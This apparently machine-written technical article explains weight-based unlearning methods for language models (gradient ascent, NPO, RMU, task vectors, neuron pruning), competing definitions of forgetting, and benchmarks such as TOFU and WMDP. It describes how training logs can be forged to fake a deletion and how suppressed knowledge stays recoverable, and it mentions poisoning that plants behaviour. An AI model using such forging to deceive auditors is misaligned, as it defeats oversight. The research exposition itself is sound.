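# Unlearning by changing a language model's weights: evaluation metrics, task neurons and the interpretability of edits

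## How unlearning by changing weights works, and the three gaps named in 2024

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen content, such as one person's data, a book or a dangerous skill, from a trained model while keeping everything else. The field began in response to privacy law, in particular the "right to be forgotten" in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and has since widened because of copyright disputes and fears of misuse. The most direct method is to retrain the model without the unwanted data, but for a large language model this takes far too much computation to repeat for every request. Parameter-tuning unlearning needs less computation because it starts from the finished model. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by further training, by arithmetic on the weights or by removing neurons.

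In April 2024, Xu (2024) ended a review of these methods in *Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models* with one sentence on what they lacked. Xu wrote that they showed promise but left room for improvement in "explicit evaluation metrics", "the specialization of neurons for specific tasks" and "the interpretability of parameter-tuning". The first gap is how to measure whether the content has gone, when all anyone sees is that the model no longer produces it. The second is whether particular units inside the network serve particular tasks, so that an engineer could remove a skill by removing its units. The third is whether anyone can tell from the changed weights what the change did.

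Xu offered this as a summary without arguing for it, and the field has changed a lot since. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 180 papers, compared 18 benchmarks and sorted the metrics for memorised knowledge into ten categories, so a shortage of metrics is no longer the problem. The complaint about interpretability is less dated. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, still object that researchers judge methods almost entirely by accuracy and privacy scores, which don't explain why unlearning succeeded or failed in a given layer. The three questions are therefore still worth asking, even though Xu's survey is out of date. Understanding why they are hard requires knowing what the methods do to the weights.

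### A forget loss plus a retain loss

An unlearning request comes with two collections of text. The forget set holds the examples whose influence is to go. The retain set holds examples on which the model should stay as it was. Most methods then solve one optimisation problem, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y|x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y|x;\theta)\big].$$

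Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is its answer. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model gets worse on the forget set $D_f$. The retain loss $\ell_r$ rises as the model gets worse on the retain set $D_r$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. Training computes how each weight affects the total loss, then changes each weight slightly to lower that total.

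The usual retain loss is the ordinary training loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the model gives to the answer. It rewards the model for being right. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also describes a common alternative, which penalises any difference between the new model's predictions on the retain set and the old model's. This preserves the old model's mistakes as well as its knowledge. Another survey from April 2024, *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues, 2024), adds a practical requirement to the two in the formula, which is that the procedure must be fast and scalable.

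### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

The simplest forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, $\ell_f = \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$. Lowering it makes the answer less probable. Training lowered the ordinary loss, so raising that loss on the forget set should roughly undo the training. This method is called gradient ascent, or gradient difference when a retain loss is added.

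Because $\log \pi_\theta$ has no lower limit, the loss keeps improving as a probability falls from one in a hundred to one in a million to one in a trillion. This is destructive because the updates push hardest when the answer is already almost gone. If the model gives the answer a probability $p$, the push on that answer's score is proportional to $1-p$, which is about 0.1 when the model is 90 per cent sure and nearly 1 when $p$ is close to zero. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the result catastrophic collapse. The model's general performance drops quickly to zero, its output turns to gibberish, and even the quality of the forgetting improves only briefly before it falls too. An earlier paper, *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022), used gradient ascent to make GPT-2 Large, a small language model, less toxic.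 The toxic outputs disappeared, but perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, rose from 16.4 to more than ten billion.

A retain loss slows the collapse without removing its cause. One can also stop early, but Zhang's group found that the right time to stop varied from case to case, with no pattern they could find.

### NPO and SimNPO

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) gives the forget loss a floor. Zhang and colleagues took it from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. They treated each forget example as the worse answer and dropped the better one. Writing $\pi_0$ for the model before unlearning, the loss on one example is

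$$\ell_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

It cannot go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight,

$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta}+\pi_0(y|x)^{\beta}},$$

and this weight does the useful work. Take $\beta=1$. At the start the two probabilities are equal and $w=1$. When the answer has become ten times less probable than it was, $w$ is about 0.18, and at a hundred times less probable it is about 0.02, so examples that the model has already lost stop pulling on the weights. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $w$ approaches 1 everywhere and NPO turns back into gradient ascent. For a simple logistic classifier the same group proved that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with its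 logarithm under NPO.

Fan and colleagues found a weakness in the comparison with $\pi_0$. Because the new model begins as a copy of the old one, $w$ is 1 for every example on the first step, and early NPO is just gradient ascent. The comparison also measures progress from wherever each example happened to start, so the method can spend effort on answers the model barely knew while it neglects those it knew by heart. Their variant, SimNPO, leaves out the old model and divides by the length of the answer in tokens, $|y|$:

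$$\ell_{\mathrm{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\gamma\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\gamma$ is a margin, normally zero. Short answers now get more weight. That was where NPO had done worst: on a benchmark of questions about invented authors, a score of closeness to the retrained reference (a model trained without the forget set, for which the best value is 1) stood at 0.58 for the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 for the longer half.

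All four of these losses depend only on the probabilities the model assigns to texts. In their standard form, they allow every weight in the network to change, and the gradient alone determines which ones do. They also don't specify what the model should answer in place of the old answer. Training it to reply "I don't know" would provide a replacement, but Zhang's group observed that models trained this way gave the same reply to commonsense questions. Models trained with NPO and a retain loss tended instead to produce a fluent sentence of the right form with the wrong facts.

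### RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the network. A language model keeps a vector for each token of the text, its running state, and passes it from layer to layer; each layer adds something to it. RMU picks one layer $\ell$ and trains the model so that, on forget text, the state at that layer moves towards a fixed random vector. With $h_\theta(t)$ for the state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, $h_0(t)$ for the same state in the original model, $u$ for a random direction of length one and $c$ for a scale, the two losses are

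$$\ell_f = \|h_\theta(t) - c\,u\|^2, \qquad \ell_r = \|h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\|^2 .$$

The retain loss holds the states on retain text where they were. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the method together with a test of hazardous knowledge, reports that updating only layer $\ell$ and the two before it is enough. The first version of the method, called CUT, steered the states along the difference between a prompt that called the model a novice in some subject and one that called it an expert. A random direction later replaced this more meaningful one, which suggests that the method works mostly by moving the state somewhere useless. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) supports that reading by showing in theory that the steering lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical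 answers. It also reports that the method is less effective in middle and later layers.

RMU does restrict where the change happens, but the choice of layers comes from trial and error. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), for example, tunes the target layer, the layers to update and the scale, and how concentrated the edit is depends on these settings. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) objects that the push is unstructured and ignores which features of the state carry the unwanted knowledge. RMU also leaves the layers after $\ell$ unchanged, along with any knowledge they hold. *The WMDP Benchmark* itself concedes that, with only three layers changed, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", although simple classifiers trained on the unlearned model's internal states recovered the right answers only slightly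 more often than chance.

### Subtracting a task vector

Ilharco and colleagues do without a forget loss altogether. They first train the model *towards* the unwanted behaviour, then record how its weights moved, and finally move the original weights the opposite way:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{original}} - \lambda\,\tau .$$

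The task vector $\tau$ is the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on highly toxic comments and subtracting the resulting task vector from the original weights reduced toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9, whereas gradient ascent raised it to ten billion.

Subtraction changes every weight that fine-tuning changed, in fixed proportion to the original change. It does not separate the part of $\tau$ that concerns toxicity from the part that concerns, for example, the informal style of internet comments. The method also does not determine how much to subtract, so the experimenters choose $\lambda$ by trying values on held-out data. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) shows how much that choice matters in image classifiers, using task vectors transferred from other models. Subtraction at half strength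 lowered accuracy by 23.0 percentage points on the target task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two control tasks. At full strength, the losses were 35.2 points on the target and 4.5 and 6.7 on the controls. Beyond that, accuracy on the target and control tasks fell in parallel, so further subtraction damaged the model indiscriminately.

Xu thought the merit of such arithmetic was debatable and asked for more theory. Tang and colleagues supply some in *UNMERGE*. They treat the weight change from ordinary fine-tuning as a mixture of what the model learned from the forget data and from the retain data, then estimate the forget part layer by layer and subtract it. They tested this mostly on image models, with one preliminary test on a language model with three billion weights.

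### The feed-forward layer as a sum of value vectors

The last family removes neurons, and to follow it one needs a closer look at the layers. A transformer, the usual architecture of a language model, alternates attention layers, which carry information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token's state separately. The feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the output of one of them as

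$$y = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i + b .$$

A neuron here is one hidden unit together with its incoming and outgoing weights. Neuron $i$ takes the dot product of the input state $x$ and its incoming weights, the key vector $k_i$. The function $f$ turns the result into the neuron's activation; in the simplest version, $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron then multiplies its outgoing weights, the value vector $v_i$, by the activation and adds the result to the layer's output. The constant $b$ is the same for every input. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the state has dimensions, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

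As a toy example, suppose a layer has three neurons whose value vectors act directly on the model's scores for two words, Oslo and Bergen, in that order.

- Neuron 1 has activation 1 when the text mentions an invented person, Lena Orr. Its value vector is (2, 0).
- Neuron 2 has activation 1 on the words "lives in". Its value vector is (1, 1), which favours both cities equally.
- Neuron 3 has activation 1 on the words "capital of Norway". Its value vector is (3, 0).

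On the prompt "Lena Orr lives in", neurons 1 and 2 are active, and the layer outputs (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1), so Oslo leads by 2. On "The capital of Norway is", only neuron 3 is active, and the layer outputs (3, 0), so Oslo leads by 3.

In a real layer, many neurons are active at once. The 16-layer model that Geva's group studied had 4,096 neurons in each layer, and a typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of them. Human annotators looked at the 25 text fragments that most strongly activated each of 160 sampled neurons. For every neuron they found at least one recurring pattern, such as a shared last word in the lower layers or a shared topic in the upper ones. This is good evidence that keys respond to recognisable patterns, though it covers only their strongest activations. It is weaker evidence that one neuron holds one fact, because in at least 68 per cent of examples the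 layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single value vector in it.

### Removing neurons

Selective pruning, by Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, deletes the neurons that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set. The method runs both sets through the model and records each neuron's activations. A neuron's importance to a set is, in the main version, the average size of its activation there, ignoring the sign. Its score is the ratio

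$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{\text{importance on the forget set}}{\text{importance on the retain set}+\epsilon},$$

with a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero. The procedure sets the incoming weights, the incoming bias and the outgoing weights of the highest-scoring 2 per cent of neurons to zero, then measures again and repeats. In the toy layer, with Lena Orr as the target, it would delete neuron 1. The same recipe works on attention layers, where a neuron is one dimension of what an attention head has gathered from other tokens before writing it back to the state. From such experiments the two researchers concluded that neurons do specialise by task, and theirs is the study that Xu cites on that point.

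This is the only family of methods that identifies the units it removes. But it scores neurons by how active they are, which need not match how much they contribute. A neuron with a large activation and a tiny value vector contributes almost nothing. The measurement is repeated because, as Pochinkov and Schoots note, when one part of a network is removed, a "backup" part often takes over its job. A single round can therefore miss neurons that matter only after others have been removed.

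### Why the outputs do not determine the edit

Suppose that, in the toy layer, the forget set is "Lena Orr lives in" and the retain set is "The capital of Norway is". The aim is to make Oslo and Bergen equally likely on the forget prompt without changing the output on the retain prompt. At least four edits do this. The first sets neuron 1's value vector to zero. The second sets neuron 1's key to zero, so that it never activates. The third leaves neuron 1 intact and changes neuron 2's value vector from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), which cancels the fact instead of deleting it. The fourth is the edit gradient training would make if it could change only the value vectors and stopped once the two cities were equally likely. Neurons 1 and 2 are equally active on the forget prompt, so the gradient would change their value vectors equally, and each would receive half the correction.

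| Oslo's lead over Bergen | "Lena Orr lives in" (forget) | "The capital of Norway is" (retain) | "Lena Orr's home town is" | "Ivo Berg lives in" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron 1: value vector zeroed | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 1: key zeroed | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2: value vector changed | 0 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Gradient training, value vectors only | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

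The four edits are identical in the two columns that the objective covers, so no forget or retain loss on those outputs could distinguish them. They differ elsewhere. After the third edit, a rephrased question retrieves the fact at full strength, and the model is now biased about where strangers live. After the second, the outputs look perfect, but the vector (2, 0) is still in the weights, and repairing one key would make it usable again.

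A real model leaves far more freedom, because a forget set of a few hundred questions places only a few hundred constraints on several billion weights. As a control, Ilharco and colleagues added a random vector of the same size as their task vector to every layer of GPT-2 Large. The share of toxic outputs stayed at 4.8 per cent and perplexity at 16.4, so the size of an edit is evidently a poor guide to its effect. Losses on internal states rule out some weight changes but still leave a choice. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) considers a model that should forget that one parent was a florist and the other a game developer. If RMU sends every forget token to the same vector, later layers receive the same input for both parents, and the model must give the same answer for both. But this collapse is only the most extreme way to make the states uninformative, and they could be uninformative while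 still differing from one another.

This freedom connects Xu's three gaps. A metric computed from answers cannot distinguish the four edits unless someone asks the right further question. Knowing which neuron carries the fact would help, because one could check whether that neuron had changed. Reading the edit itself would also help, but a reader cannot interpret the change from (1, 1) to (−1, 1) without already knowing what neuron 2 does. Progress on any one of the three gaps therefore depends on the other two. Even a reader who knew everything about the toy layer would still have to decide whether the second edit counts as forgetting, since it leaves the fact in the weights with nothing to activate it.

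## What it would mean for a model to have forgotten

On the most common definition, a model has forgotten something if nobody can tell it from a model trained without the forget set. The second toy edit passes this test if we compare only outputs, which look like those of a network never trained on data about Lena Orr, but it fails if we compare weights.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

The starting weights and the order of the examples depend on a random seed, so two training runs on the same data produce different networks. Because retraining has no single result for the unlearned model to match, the definition requires that unlearning be as likely as retraining to produce any given model.

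Let $D$ be all the training data and $D_f$ the forget set within it. Let $A$ be the training procedure, so that $A(D)$ is the random model that comes out of training on $D$. Let $U$ be the unlearning procedure, which takes the trained model, the forget set and, if it needs them, the data. With $\mathcal{L}(\cdot)$ for the probability distribution of a random model, exact unlearning means

$$\mathcal{L}\big(U(A(D),D_f,D)\big)=\mathcal{L}\big(A(D\setminus D_f)\big)$$

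for every $D$ and every $D_f$ within it. There are ways to achieve this without retraining everything. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, describes one that splits the training data into $N$ parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model whose part held the data, at roughly $1/N$ of the cost. But the developer has to plan for this before training. As Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out, nobody can retrofit it to a finished model. Parameter-tuning methods start from a finished model, so they have to aim for an approximation.

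The usual approximate definition dates from 2021 and borrows its form from differential privacy, a theory of how much the result of a computation may reveal about one person's data. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, state it as a pair of inequalities:

$$\Pr[A(D\setminus D_f)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),D_f,D)\in R]+\delta,$$
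$$\Pr[U(A(D),D_f,D)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus D_f)\in R]+\delta.$$

Here $R$ is any set of models, such as all those that answer a certain question correctly, and the inequalities must hold for every $R$. The number $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ adds a small absolute allowance for rare cases in which the ratio is larger. For example, if $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.001$ and 20 per cent of retrained models fall in $R$, then between 18.0 and 22.2 per cent of unlearned models must too. Setting $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to zero gives the exact definition.

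This is extremely demanding when applied to weights. Let $R$ be the set of networks in which neuron 1's key is exactly zero. Retraining practically never produces such a network, while the second toy edit always does, so the second inequality fails unless $\delta$ is 1. The first edit, which deletes the value vector and looks like the cleanest of the four, fails for the same reason. Researchers therefore often compare outputs instead. Both edits pass that comparison on the toy example's four prompts, provided that a network that had never been trained on text about Lena Orr would give equal scores to Oslo and Bergen.

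Even comparing outputs takes a lot of computation, because they have to be compared as distributions. Liu describes a 2023 competition in which entrants had to produce 512 unlearned copies of a small image network for comparison with 512 retrained ones. Entries were scored on how closely they matched the retrained networks. Retrained networks themselves scored about 0.19, the winner about 0.12 and plain gradient ascent about 0.06. Retraining a large language model even once to provide a reference is usually impractical. The theory is also incomplete, since many of the proofs cover only convex losses, which neural networks do not have, and nobody has settled how small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ should be.

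### Why the lowest score is not the best one

A model retrained without the forget set may still answer some forget-set questions correctly, because it can learn the same thing from other documents or work it out from general patterns. Under this definition, a correctly unlearned model should answer those questions too. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a forget set of two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still recognises the two circles, because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars do. Unlearning in this sense removes only the extra knowledge that came from training on those particular examples.

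Suppose the forget set contains the question "What does Lena Orr's mother do?" with the answer "Her mother is a baker", and the score is the share of the answer's words that the model reproduces. The original model scores 1.0. The retrained reference, which was trained without data about the family, answers "Her father was a teacher". This shares "her" and "a" with the true answer, so it scores 2/5, or 0.4. A model that always replies "I don't know" scores 0.0, which is 0.4 away from the reference, while a model that scored 0.5 would be only 0.1 away. The refusing model would rank first only if the score were read as a measure of leftover knowledge.

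Matching the reference's average score is not enough either. A model that answered 40 per cent of the forget questions perfectly and refused the rest would also average 0.4, yet it would have retained 40 per cent of the material. The comparison has to cover how the scores are distributed across questions as well as their mean.

### The case for a single meaning

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that "unlearning" should mean only making a model at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. The paper leaves the measure of distance open but requires the baseline to be the retrained model. It sorts most of what language model researchers call unlearning into five other aims, which can overlap.

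| Aim | Typical means | Effect on a forget question |
|---|---|---|
| Output suppression | Gradient ascent, NPO | The old answer becomes improbable |
| Representation obfuscation | RMU, training towards uncertainty | The model becomes unsure or incoherent |
| Knowledge editing | Training on replacement answers | The model asserts something else |
| Refusal | Training on "I don't know" | The model declines to answer |
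| Inference-time filtering | Filters, prompts, limits on word choice | The weights stay as they were and the surrounding system blocks the answer |

On this view, even if gradient ascent, NPO and RMU work as designed, they don't count as unlearning unless someone shows that the result resembles a retrained model. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, instead sort methods by intention, so they put gradient ascent, NPO and the subtraction of task vectors under removal and RMU under suppression. The two papers disagree more about labels than about what the methods can do, since *SoK* also finds no theory that guarantees removal in language models and no direct evidence that gradient ascent achieves it.

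Yoon and colleagues say the label matters because the other aims depend on somebody's policy. If a model should forget how to make bombs, someone must decide whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry. If it should forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone must decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. A training set doesn't determine the answers. A forget set leaves less to decide, because the data are given and retraining determines what should change.

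### Derived capabilities

Their strongest example concerns what they call derived capabilities, skills that a model gains from the forget set but that go well beyond its contents. A company trains its model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning traces (worked solutions) from another firm's model. The company's model gets better at mathematics, and the other firm later demands that the company unlearn the data.

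Suppose the model solves 70 per cent of unfamiliar problems after training on the traces and would have solved 50 per cent without them. An unlearning method then makes it refuse every problem in the trace set. Its score on the forget set drops to zero, but it still solves 70 per cent of unfamiliar problems, so the company has kept nearly everything it gained from the data. Under the retraining standard, the model should have fallen back to 50 per cent, but an ordinary test of retained ability would count the 70 per cent as a success.

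Yoon and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to include new problems that test the suspected skill, and to use the retrained reference to judge how much of it should remain. They accept that correct unlearning can make a model less useful. A method designed to preserve the skill may be valuable, but it is not unlearning. Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples to induce bad behaviour, is a less hypothetical case of the same issue. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which existing methods often failed to remove the induced behaviour.

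### Hazardous knowledge and the limits of the retraining standard

All this suits data that someone has a right to withdraw much better than it suits dangerous knowledge. A developer who wants a model to lose the ability to help with a biological weapon doesn't care which documents the ability came from. If a retrained model would still have that ability, matching the retrained model doesn't achieve the developer's goal.

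Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define unlearning as removing both the target's influence and "associated model capabilities". The forget set need not come from the training data, and can instead consist of synthetic examples that represent a concept. They consider removing data influence crucial for intellectual property, and removing capabilities the more practical goal for safety.

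Bogen and colleagues give reasons to expect that a model retrained without the forget set would often keep the unwanted ability. They observe that one can derive the formulas of toxic molecules from an ordinary high-school chemistry curriculum, so a model might still be able to work them out if every dangerous paper were deleted. They also give a real example from image generation. CommonCanvas was trained only on openly licensed pictures, with no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw a recognisable Mickey because those pictures included personal photographs of him taken at places like Disney World.

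One response is to keep retraining as the standard but leave out more of the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues propose comparing the unlearned model with one trained without any example of the behaviour, including examples outside the forget set. They call this broader goal "unlearning" and the narrower one "untraining", the reverse of what Yoon, Jun and No recommend. They concede that it may be impossible in practice to list every example. The chemistry case suggests that the ability might survive even if every example were listed and left out. In their illustration, Triantafillou and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a model trained without any examples of the behaviour gets it wrong.

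The alternative is to drop the retrained model as a reference and require only that the capability be absent. This is the natural aim for safety, but the main advantage of the retrained model is that it shows where to stop. Without it, someone has to decide how much ordinary chemistry may be lost along with the dangerous part. Absence is also hard to maintain in use. Bogen and colleagues note that a user can paste the missing information into the prompt, and the model may then reason about it as if it had never been removed.

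Yoon and colleagues reply that they accept these goals but object to giving them the same name and then reusing one another's metrics. They would allow a qualifier such as "data" or "behaviour" unlearning if each came with its own standard of evidence. Where retraining costs too much, they suggest a stated substitute, such as a saved copy of the model from before the forget data entered training. The argument about the word is therefore fairly easy to settle, but the choice of standard still matters because equivalence to retraining and safety can require opposite edits. If a retrained model could still help with a weapon, equivalence requires keeping that ability, while safety requires removing it. With the mathematics traces, equivalence requires losing a harmless skill that a safety team would have no reason to remove.

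For some purposes neither standard is necessary. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 European court ruling that required Google to hide certain personal information from search results, but not necessarily to delete it from storage. Hiding is enough only while the operator controls access. Anyone who holds a language model's weights can probe or retrain it, so it matters whether an edit suppresses content or removes it. Suppression means that the model no longer gives the content but someone can still recover it from the weights. Removal means that recovering the content is no easier than it would be from the retrained reference. The second toy edit is suppression, because repairing one key brings back Lena Orr's address. Even removal may be too little for hazardous knowledge, because the reference itself may have that knowledge.

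### What the final weights cannot prove

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show that a developer cannot use a model's weights to prove that it was retrained without one person's data, because different datasets can lead to the same weights. For example, the line fitted through the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) is y = 2x. Removing any one of the points leaves the line unchanged, so nobody can tell from the line alone which points were used to fit it.

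Their argument extends this to neural networks, and to developers who hand over a full log of the training. Such a log records the weights $w_i$ before each step and the batch of examples $x_i$ used in it. To check the log, an auditor recomputes every step with the update rule $g$ and accepts it if

$$\|w_{i+1}-g(w_i,x_i)\|\le\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a small tolerance for rounding differences between machines. A dishonest developer leaves the weights alone and edits the log. Wherever a batch contained the unwanted example, the developer substitutes another batch that leads to almost the same update. Thudi's group calls this forging.

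Forging is possible because an update averages over its batch. Let $\sigma^2$ be the total variance of the update from a single example. For a batch of $b$ examples, the probability that the averaged update lies further than $\tau$ from its expected value is at most $\sigma^2/(b\tau^2)$. With $\sigma^2=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, this bound is 10 per cent for a batch of 1,000 and 1 per cent for a batch of 10,000. Two updates that are both within $\tau$ of the expected value are within $2\tau$ of each other, so large batches are nearly interchangeable. If the number and length of the logs are limited, the probability that one dataset can forge another from the same source approaches 1 as the batches grow.

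Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. For a sample of the steps that had used a given image, they drew random batches from the remaining images and kept the one with the closest update. With batches of 1,000, the error was about one millionth. When they drew from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data, it stayed below one ten-thousandth. They forged only individual steps in one small network, and they don't claim that the forgeries would pass every possible check. Liu and colleagues mention later work which found that the errors of forged logs may differ from those of genuine training, so a careful auditor might catch the forgery, though one who has only the final weights would have much less evidence.

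Thudi's group concludes that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm, and that a credible claim needs outside evidence that the developer ran it. They add that this invalidates all existing approximate methods, which seems too strong if that includes the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ definition. That definition already describes a procedure over all its random seeds, so a single set of weights, which is one draw from the distribution, could never confirm the guarantee by itself. For methods with a proven guarantee, the group's argument requires only that someone check that the developer used the method. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) instead replaces the unknown retrained model with a condition of statistical independence that an auditor can test on outputs. It proves that this condition, together with a requirement on usefulness, implies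 approximate unlearning.

Because of forging, inspecting a model's weights cannot establish which data it trained on. A network with no trace of Lena Orr may have trained on her biography, and one that encodes her address may have learned it from a document outside the forget set. But whether someone can recover the address from the weights is a property of those weights, however they were produced. Studies of neurons and weight edits can therefore detect suppression and, with a retrained reference model, test for removal, but they cannot certify that a developer complied with a deletion request.

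## Scores computed from the model's answers

Most studies judge unlearning by asking the model questions and scoring its answers, without examining its weights. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 72 papers from 2024 and found that 82 per cent used one set of questions about what the model should forget and another about what it should keep. Researchers usually take both sets from a benchmark, a public collection of questions with rules for scoring. The benchmarks TOFU and WMDP account for 31 per cent of the papers.

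### Four benchmarks

*TOFU* (2024) contains 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors, 20 for each. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all of them and then tries to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors. The model can only have learned about these people from the fine-tuning, so a retrained reference requires only a second fine-tuning run on the remaining authors.

*MUSE* (2024) does much the same with news articles and books. It tests whether the model can still recite the text, whether it can answer questions about the text, and whether an outsider can detect that the model was trained on it. It also measures how much of the model's other ability remains, and how well a method handles larger forget sets and repeated unlearning requests.

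The other two benchmarks start from models as their developers released them. *RWKU* (2024) supplies only the names of 200 famous people to forget, with no documents about them. It has 13,131 questions about these people, more than half of them adversarial, and 11,379 questions about neighbouring knowledge that should survive. *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It checks retained knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and university subjects. Neither benchmark has a retrained reference, because information about celebrities or viruses is scattered through the model's original training data.

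| Benchmark | What should go | Task for the model | Main scores | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented authors | Answer open questions | Truth ratio, answer probability, word overlap | Yes, for forget quality |
| MUSE | News articles or books | Continue a passage, answer questions | Word overlap, membership inference | Yes, for privacy |
| RWKU | Famous people | Fill in blanks, answer questions, respond to adversarial prompts | Word overlap, membership inference | No |
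| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | Choose among four options | Accuracy | No |

On WMDP, the reference is random guessing, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25 per cent. A score of 5 per cent would be a worse result than 25, because a model could avoid the right answers that reliably only by recognising them. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent on biology and from 44.0 to 28.2 per cent on cybersecurity, which is close to guessing. Researchers still measure forgetting this way, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026).

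### Word overlap and answer probability

Open answers are harder to mark. ROUGE-L, the usual measure of word overlap, finds the longest sequence of words that the model's answer and the true answer share in the same order, allowing gaps. Recall divides the length of that sequence by the length of the true answer, and precision divides it by the length of the model's answer. TOFU uses recall. MUSE tests recitation by giving the model the opening of a passage and comparing its continuation with the original, using a score that combines recall and precision (*Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, 2024).

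Suppose the true answer is "Lena Orr was born in the city of Oslo". A model that replies "Lena Orr was born in the city of Bergen" matches eight of the nine words and gets a recall of 0.89, although it names the wrong city. A model that replies only "Oslo" is right but gets 0.11. In *OpenUnlearning*, a software library and comparison of unlearning methods, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) warn that recall can mislead in this way on TOFU, where answers are long sentences. The problem matters less for MUSE's factual questions, which mostly have one-word answers.

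Answer probability does not depend on which reply the model happens to produce. It is the probability $P(a|q)$ that the model gives to the true answer $a$ after the question $q$, corrected for the answer's length in tokens:

$$P(a|q)^{1/|a|}.$$

If a model gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.35, but the score corrected for length is 0.9. The score covers only one wording, so it can fall when the model has lost the sentence it trained on but kept the fact.

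### The truth ratio and its two-sample test

TOFU's truth ratio deals with wording by using a paraphrase of the true answer, $\tilde a$, and comparing it with $n$ wrong answers of similar form, $\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_n$. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) gives it as

$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(\hat a_i|q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a|q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

If the right answer scores 0.6 and the wrong ones average 0.2, then $R$ is 0.33. If unlearning lowers the right answer's score to 0.2, $R$ rises to 1, and the right answer no longer scores higher than the average wrong one. Papers differ on the direction of the scale. Dorna and colleagues divide the right answer's probability by the sum of the right and wrong probabilities, so their score falls as the model loses knowledge, from 0.75 to 0.5 in this example.

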